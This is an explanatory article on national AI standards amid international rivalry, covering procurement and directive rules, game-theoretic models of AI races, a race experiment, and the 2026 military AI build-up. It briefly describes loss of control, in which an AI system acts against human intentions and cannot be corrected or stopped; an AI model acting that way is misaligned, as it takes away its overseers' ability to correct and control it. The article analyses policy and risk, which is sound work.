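# National AI standards under international rivalry: the race to the bottom, military AI and unilateral restraint

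## What national AI standards, races between states and military AI are

A national AI standard is a requirement that a state sets for how people build, test or use artificial intelligence. It may be a law enforced by fines, a test systems must pass, a clause in a government contract or an internal ministry order. Governments set these standards to prevent accidents and abuse. For the most advanced systems, some also want to prevent loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it.

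A state can regulate its own AI developers but not a rival's. Many officials and strategists conclude that a country that unilaterally restricts its AI gives an advantage to countries that do not. They add that military AI makes the problem worse, because armed forces and intelligence agencies are usually exempt from national AI rules and work in secret.

### The kinds of national standard

When most people talk of regulating AI, they mean laws that bind developers. A legislature sets requirements that companies must meet before or after they release a system, and a regulator or court can punish those that don't comply. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which applies in all the bloc's member states. In the United States, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to California's governor in October to support mandatory "effective shutdown controls" and yearly independent audits,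 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Statutes are slow to pass and usually slow to repeal, which matters to a rival trying to guess whether a limit will last.

Government testing and technical standards work differently because they produce measurements and methods and need not forbid anything. Executive Order 14409, a US order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity, provides for National Security Agency tests that companies may decline. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI has suggested the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could host federal testing of advanced models. Strictly speaking, a voluntary test becomes a standard only when a law or contract makes passing it a condition of something the company wants.

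A state can set AI standards as a customer, through its procurement rules. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs a marketplace for AI products named Tradewinds. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), relaying an investigation by Wired, describes how it works. A company uploads a video of at most five minutes, a panel reviews the submissions at least once a month, and officials may then buy an accepted product without the usual competition, in several cases within a week. Late in the Biden administration, the Pentagon asked for products that promoted a culture of responsible AI and offered guardrails. In 2026 it asks for technology that makes forces more lethal and for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to help choose targets. The new wording follows a strategy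 memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026. A state can reverse a procurement standard this quickly because no statute has to change.

Internal directives bind a military's own staff and often its contractors. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires programmers to treat code written by AI as unverified, a human to approve any AI-made change to functions critical for security or safety, and teams to record which models they used. These demanding rules apply in an organisation whose head told every branch to adopt AI and to "accelerate like hell", as Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reported in *US, China race to build AI weapons* in April 2026. The weakness of a directive is that the office that issued it can withdraw it, and outsiders may never learn whether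 units follow it.

### The race to the bottom as a game

In a race to the bottom, each state lowers its standards because others have lowered theirs, or because it expects them to, and all end up worse protected. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps explain how this could happen without anyone wanting it.

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. In each cell below, the left number is State A's payoff and the right is State B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

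| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by also restraining itself and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves.

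That outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint, in which each state keeps limits on condition that the other does too, is not an equilibrium because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by dropping its limits. Unilateral restraint, in which a state keeps a limit without a matching commitment from its rival, gives that state the lowest payoff in the table.

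Now change two numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, and racing alone is worth only 3.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A should still race, since it gets 1 rather than 0. But if B restrains itself, A now prefers restraint too, since it gets 4 rather than 3. There are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if no one leaves to chase a rabbit.

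Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gives 3*p* and racing gives 1 + 4*p*, so racing is better however much A trusts B.

The required level of trust also depends on the payoffs, above all on how badly a state does if it alone holds back. If the 0 in the trust dilemma is replaced with −4, to represent a state that a rival's lead would cripple, *p* has to exceed five sixths. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who used both games to ask when rival states can cooperate, thought fear of this outcome was the strongest driver of the whole problem. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) recalls the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides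 disagreed about how bad that outcome would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Russian lead, while advocates thought a Russian lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

Repetition also changes the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis notes that if the two sides play indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice. With the numbers above, suppose that each state responds to a first breach by racing in every later round. The cheat gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so restraint is at least as good as cheating for any state that gives the later rounds, taken together, at least as much weight as the present one. For the threat to work, the other side must detect the breach through verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping a commitment. There must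 also be later rounds, so the threat loses its force if one state can win an AI race outright, as some formal models of such races assume.

Analysts can easily get these tables wrong by leaving out an outcome. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A debate about AI that compares only "we race" with "they win" also leaves out the possibility that neither side races.

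*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of relations between states, and that better models would start from the general problem of enforcing agreements without an authority above the parties. The objection has some force for AI, where governments make repeated choices among many options and companies do most of the building. The tables are still useful for making people state which payoffs they are assuming.

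### The security dilemma

Both tables treat the payoffs as fixed. In practice, states change each other's payoffs by arming, a problem known as the security dilemma. As Jervis defines it, much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often can't protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy large enough to do that could also raid German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

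Military AI already provides an example of a race between states. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces showed drones that could fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed domestic companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began producing similar drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. Frenkel and colleagues base this account on interviews with US officials. They also quote Anduril's founder, who says that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI arms as a deterrent. He sells such weapons, so he has an interest in describing them that way. Even if he is right about every country's motives, weapons that one country builds as a deterrent can still prompt its rivals to speed up their own programmes.

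The security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, according to the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). These two conditions give four possible worlds, the worst being one in which attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. AI makes at least the second condition hard to meet. An analyst can tell from a satellite photograph that a fortress is defensive because it cannot move, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the model running in it sorts hospital records, plans air strikes or does both.

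Leaders also cannot bind their successors. Jervis points out that a rival that is content now may later have a different government, which gives even a satisfied state a reason to keep its options open.

### What military AI covers in 2026

Weapons that select and attack targets on their own get most of the public attention. Many countries are working on drones that find and strike targets without a human command, and on aircraft that coordinate attacks faster than pilots could. The Pentagon requested over $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing swarms of dozens of drones that attack without human input, while Russia is building Lancet drones that circle and pick their own targets. These are US officials' claims about rival countries. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues,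 2026), a student report commissioned by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature China's systems are or whether it has fielded them.

American plans are clearer. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still a proposal, and some of the powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army has nonetheless issued orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year. By early December, the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for their part of the work, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon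 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This work is going ahead without an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", a gap that Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers critical. A limit on autonomous weapons is hard to write, let alone verify, while people disagree about what it covers.

Other systems influence which targets people see and help them choose among them, but leave the decision to fire to a human. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data company Palantir on which analysts search satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of an October 2026 BBC report, cites former officials and contractors who say that analysts fed this material into Claude,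 the language model of the American company Anthropic, and into similar models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent and was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

Even simple facts about such systems are hard to establish from outside. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. In October, the BBC's sources said the military had still been using Claude the week before, and described it as embedded in Maven. If American reporters cannot settle which company's model the Pentagon runs, a foreign government trying to verify a promise about it will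 find it even harder.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, have spread fastest. The War Department has announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 May. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), one of the two network tiers involved, Impact Level 6, holds information classified up to secret. The Pentagon also has its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and much of its use is for office work. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its people used the platform in the first five months.

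These models are dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes, because of how companies make them. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, on a large and varied body of text, and the user then sets the task by typing an instruction. A model uses the same ability to summarise a thousand insurance claims as it does to summarise a thousand intercepted messages. Other countries' armed forces also draw on civilian developers. Grantland and colleagues report that France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with the start-up Mistral AI, and that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco has shown an autonomous vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

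Military versions of AI systems can differ slightly from civilian ones. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", based on documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. AI companies also set limits on military use. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Civilian agencies were still offered Claude at a 40% discount in October 2026, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

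Because of this overlap, a national law that makes a company test its civilian model more carefully also affects the product that the armed forces buy, even if the law exempts them. Anyone who fears falling behind in military AI therefore has a reason to oppose rules that look purely civilian.

### Four positions

Some theorists of AI races hold that a state can gain by cutting safety, because skipping precautions lets it finish sooner and the prize can outweigh the added risk of disaster. Many strategists hold that restricting AI alone amounts to disarming alone, since the rival keeps building and the careful state gets the 0 in the table. Their opponents answer that an AI system beyond anyone's control would harm the winner as well as the loser, so restraint can be rational even for a state that cares only about itself. Others think national standards require little sacrifice from a country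 and barely slow its developers.

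## The case that a state gains by cutting safety

Theorists of AI races try to explain why a state would gain by racing, which a payoff table can simply assume. In their models, safety work uses up time, money or talent that a developer could have spent on getting ahead. Skipping it becomes more tempting the more a state would gain from reaching a decisive AI capability first, compared with a rival reaching it safely.

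### Why a leader with a close rival cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

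A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, a team that watches a rival succeed gets 1 − *e*, and a disaster gives every team 0. Here *e* is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A team gets *e* more from winning safely than from seeing a rival do so, so enmity in this model is the winner's advantage.

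Suppose the two leading teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. The leader picks a safety level *s*, and the second team can respond in two ways. If it stands aside, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the second team's average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. If it wants to overtake, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so it wins with a safety level just under *s* − *g*, and that is also its average payoff. Standing aside is at least as good when

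(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *g*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It therefore chooses *s* = *g*/*e*, or total safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 0.3. At enmity 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At enmity 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The scale assumes that a winner without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The leader is the more capable team, wins every time and does not want a disaster, but it still cuts safety because its rival would otherwise overtake it.

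Both teams could do better than this. At enmity 0.5, the race gives the leader an average of 0.6 and the second team 0.3. If the second team stood aside and the leader took every precaution, the leader would get 1 and the second team 0.5. But once the leader had slowed down to take those precautions, the second team could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.7 and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the leader would need some reason to believe a promise to stand aside.

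The result also depends on how much safety slows progress. In the model, each unit of precaution lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the leader's safety would rise, by the same derivation, from 0.3 to 0.6 at enmity 1 and from 0.6 to the maximum of 1 at enmity 0.5. If precautions didn't lower the score at all, nobody would have a reason to skip them. So the case for cutting safety is only as strong as the evidence that real safety rules slow developers down. For the same reason, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that funders direct research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

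### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. In one version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In another, no team knows even its own. They thought this second version was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

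They draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter a lot compared with anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these average chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
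| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only make a victory it would have had anyway more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, which can happen however capable the two are.

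Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they note an exception, shown in the second row. With less enmity and a smaller µ, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. They also find that more competitors usually increase the danger, as the third row shows, and suggest encouraging groups to merge. But when information is private and µ is large, extra teams reduce the danger because they make it less likely that a weak team taking risks will win.

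All of this assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and model two states in a race with an element of luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*m k*₁) / [exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.3, a state has a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, and the leader's safety comes out as *g*/*e* again.

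Luck makes cutting safety less attractive, because a state takes on more risk of disaster for only a slightly better chance of winning. It also changes the finding about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. This is because two states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to decisiveness. If a tiny cut in safety would settle the race, both make it, and if it would barely change the odds, both return to caution. States that don't know each other's capability adjust much less. One earlier result still holds in this model. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, run no more risk than states that know only their own.

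Whether openness between rivals would make an AI race safer depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas. Present-day AI arguably belongs in the first group. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a decade in which developers steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power. But they also point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. Reliable public knowledge of who is ahead may therefore be impossible.

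Mistaken beliefs can start a race that the facts would not have justified. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and the Soviet Union had 4. In their opposite case, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its rivals. Their four cases, one for each combination of public or private knowledge with a small or large gap, were picked to fit the model, so they illustrate it but can't test it.

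These results do not count against verifying compliance with an agreement. In these models a state learns how capable its rival is, whereas an inspector would tell it whether the rival is keeping a safety commitment. That knowledge would help the leader discussed above decide whether to believe a promise to stand aside.

### How much the winner gets

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins the whole prize and that only the winner's safety matters. Both assumptions are questionable. Dropping one increases the danger, and dropping the other reduces it.

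The race is more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running risky tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which both states' precautions affect safety, and find that risk grows with the loser's share of responsibility for safety. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit, so each leaves more of the work to the other.

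The racers have less reason to take risks if the prize is smaller or shorter-lived than they suppose. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent attacker, and others who think that spies would soon erase any lead. These doubts matter a good deal, since cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the worked example doubled the leader's safety. But they only help if governments share them, because a government that believes the winner will dominate the world will cut corners even if it is wrong.

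A large lead may not make a state safer either. With *s* = *g*/*e*, a bigger gap always makes the leader more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In that model, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. An American strategy of getting far enough ahead of China to be able to take precautions could therefore backfire if the two countries were hostile enough.

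### When accelerating is a country's best reply

Governments make cruder choices than picking a safety level between 0 and 1, such as whether to push their developers to go faster. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk.

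The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. This loss represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

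Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. These numbers are invented, and they give one country the following average payoffs:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When the shared cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, since accelerating pays better whatever the rival does (7 against 6, or 5 against 3). When the cost is 3, they face a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game: a country whose rival keeps to the baseline now gets 6 by doing the same and only 5 by accelerating. In general the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

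(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival doesn't, which is the extra chance of being first times the winner's advantage. In the example this is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes when the shared loss passes 2.

In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. This would hold however large the cost was, because in the model the full cost applies as soon as one country accelerates and does not rise when the second joins in, so the second country avoids no danger by holding back. This is a strong assumption, and anyone who cites the model to show that restraint is futile against a racing rival relies heavily on it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If the second added an extra cost *d*, it would do better to pause alone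 whenever *d* exceeded (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Rendall and colleagues also list among their limitations that cutting safety might not speed a country up. Hasty development might cause small accidents and a public backlash, which could stall the work and shrink the lead. A country might also do well by coming second and copying the leader. They note evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. If so, the two countries may have different goals, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In a trust dilemma, that would be a reason for the United States to hold back too.

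The model also treats each country as one player whose government sets the pace and whose companies follow. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use is hard to reconcile with that assumption. A government that wanted to accelerate might not get its developers to do so on its terms, and companies might race when their government would prefer them not to.

Both governments in the model also agree on how big the prize and the danger are. Suppose instead that one puts the shared danger at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would have kept to the baseline if its rival had shared its view, but now it accelerates too. So one government that sees little danger is enough to start the race.

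The contest goes on for years, so Abraham and colleagues also model it as a repeated choice. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. If it doesn't, both countries collect returns from the AI they have so far. Suppose that each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, and that the shared cost is still 1. Suppose also that these returns are 1 for each country if both keep to the baseline, 0.8 for each if both accelerate, and 1.5 for a country that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping to the agreement is worth 15 to a country and breaking it is worth about 13. If the chance is 50%, keeping to it is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 7.15.

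Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain to punish cheating. States must also do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race before AGI arrives. As in the simpler repeated game, the threat of punishment works only with verification, which Abraham and colleagues emphasize.

### When someone may detect unsafe work

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which developers that skip precautions risk being caught. Such a developer moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. In every round there is also some chance that its conduct comes to light, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

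Their most striking results concern short races for a huge prize, in which the income from each round hardly matters. If the prize's value divided by the number of rounds a careful developer needs is 1, two careful developers tie and earn 1/2 each per round. Two careless ones finish sooner and average *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each per round. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize and averages *s*(1 − *p*), and the careful one gets nothing.

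With these payoffs, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But if each is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival, a developer does better by being careful only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, yet careless development spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this range. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation, and below 33%, regulation makes them worse off.

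The chance of being caught appears in neither formula, because a developer that gets caught stays in the race and loses only one round's income, which is trivial next to the prize. In one simulation, developers had a 50% chance of being caught in every round, and carelessness still became the norm when the risk of a setback was 60%. Detection works much better in very long races, where income along the way matters more than a distant prize. Careless development becomes rare in those races once either the chance of detection or the risk of a setback is high enough.

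A regulator could solve the short-race problem with a penalty large enough to threaten the prize, such as barring the offender from releasing its system. Governments can penalize companies this way, but no authority above them can do the same, so a state that catches a rival cutting corners can only retaliate, for instance by speeding up its own development.

Two features of the model make it a weak guide to rivalry between states. It assumes a population of players who copy whoever does well, but a few governments in a race that may happen only once have little chance to learn this way. It also measures social welfare by what the players earn, so when Han and colleagues find that carelessness is better for everyone at low risk, "everyone" means the developers. They report the same results when a setback also harms the other racers, but the model doesn't count effects on people outside the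 race.

### What people did when they played a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a version of this model into an online game. They recruited 471 people through the platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. From the sixth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

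A winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10% in the first group, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. Over a typical nine-round game, two players who always played safe would average 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe would average about 61 in the first group, 27 in the second and 7 in the third.

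Players still chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The finding in the paper's title comes from post hoc analyses and is fragile. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each extra step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

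The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the same analysis, for a player who had just been safe and was in a roughly level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless from the start, the figure was about 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations establishes cause and effect.

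The experiment is some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, which a race to the bottom requires. It is weaker evidence about governments, which deliberate for months and answer to advisers, voters and allies. A setback in the experiment also cost only the reckless winner a few pounds and did not affect the other player's earnings, so players did not have to consider whether copying a reckless rival would make a shared disaster more likely.

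## The case that restricting AI alone amounts to disarming alone

Applying a model of an AI race to real countries requires judging how large the winner's advantage is and how much safety slows development. Many American officials and strategists have firm views on both, and conclude that restricting AI unilaterally amounts to disarming unilaterally.

The argument needs five premises:

1. A lead in AI becomes a lead in military power.
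2. Restrictions at home slow a country's AI.
3. Rivals will not adopt the same restrictions.
4. A country that falls behind cannot catch up in time.
5. Falling behind is worse than the danger that the restrictions would have prevented.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. A premise can also be true of one kind of restriction and false of another.

### From AI to military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo signed on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and calls the competition an arms race. President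 Donald Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", using the name he wants the world to adopt for AI (RedState, *Trump*, 2026).

By mid-2026, China's openly released models trailed the best American ones by three to six months on some assessments and by about seven on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, reports these figures and calls a lead this small "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them better to its data and command systems.

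If Estes is right, a rule that delays the newest models by a few months does an army little harm, but a rule that slows their adoption could do it a lot. This is a less effective reply to Aschenbrenner, who has in mind systems far beyond today's. The slow adoption of chatbots is weak evidence about how quickly an army could use a superintelligence.

### How much rules slow development

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their military intelligence. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes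 his caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to the Pentagon's own rules. His memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks".

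Neither man estimated how many months of delay any particular rule would cause. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether a rule would lose the race or delay a product by a week. Both sides of this dispute also have commercial interests in it. Vance warned that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Companies that want no rules can also use the Chinese threat to serve their own interests. Meta spent over $85 million on a campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

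### Whether China would follow

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an AI treaty would restrain the United States but not China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they say that Beijing has two reasons to favour international limits on AI. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make Americans obey a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else. They conclude that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" for the United States to stay ahead.

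Dodge and Hochberg cite as precedents Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's breaches of arms control treaties. On their account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to respond. Better verification would not have helped, which weakens the case that inspections alone could make AI limits work. But their claim about China's intentions is still a prediction. A country that gains from mutual limits also has a reason to keep them if cheating would end them, as in the repeated games described earlier.

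Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a milder view in May 2026, saying that China was willing to have serious discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". If he is right, an agreement is possible, but slowing down first would deprive the United States of the leverage it needs to get one.

In public, Chinese officials call for restraint. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to United Nations weapons talks, China rejected the pursuit of absolute military advantage and endorsed meaningful human control over AI systems, according to a June 2026 column in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, as Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports. In September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "institutional guardrails" to protect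 peace.

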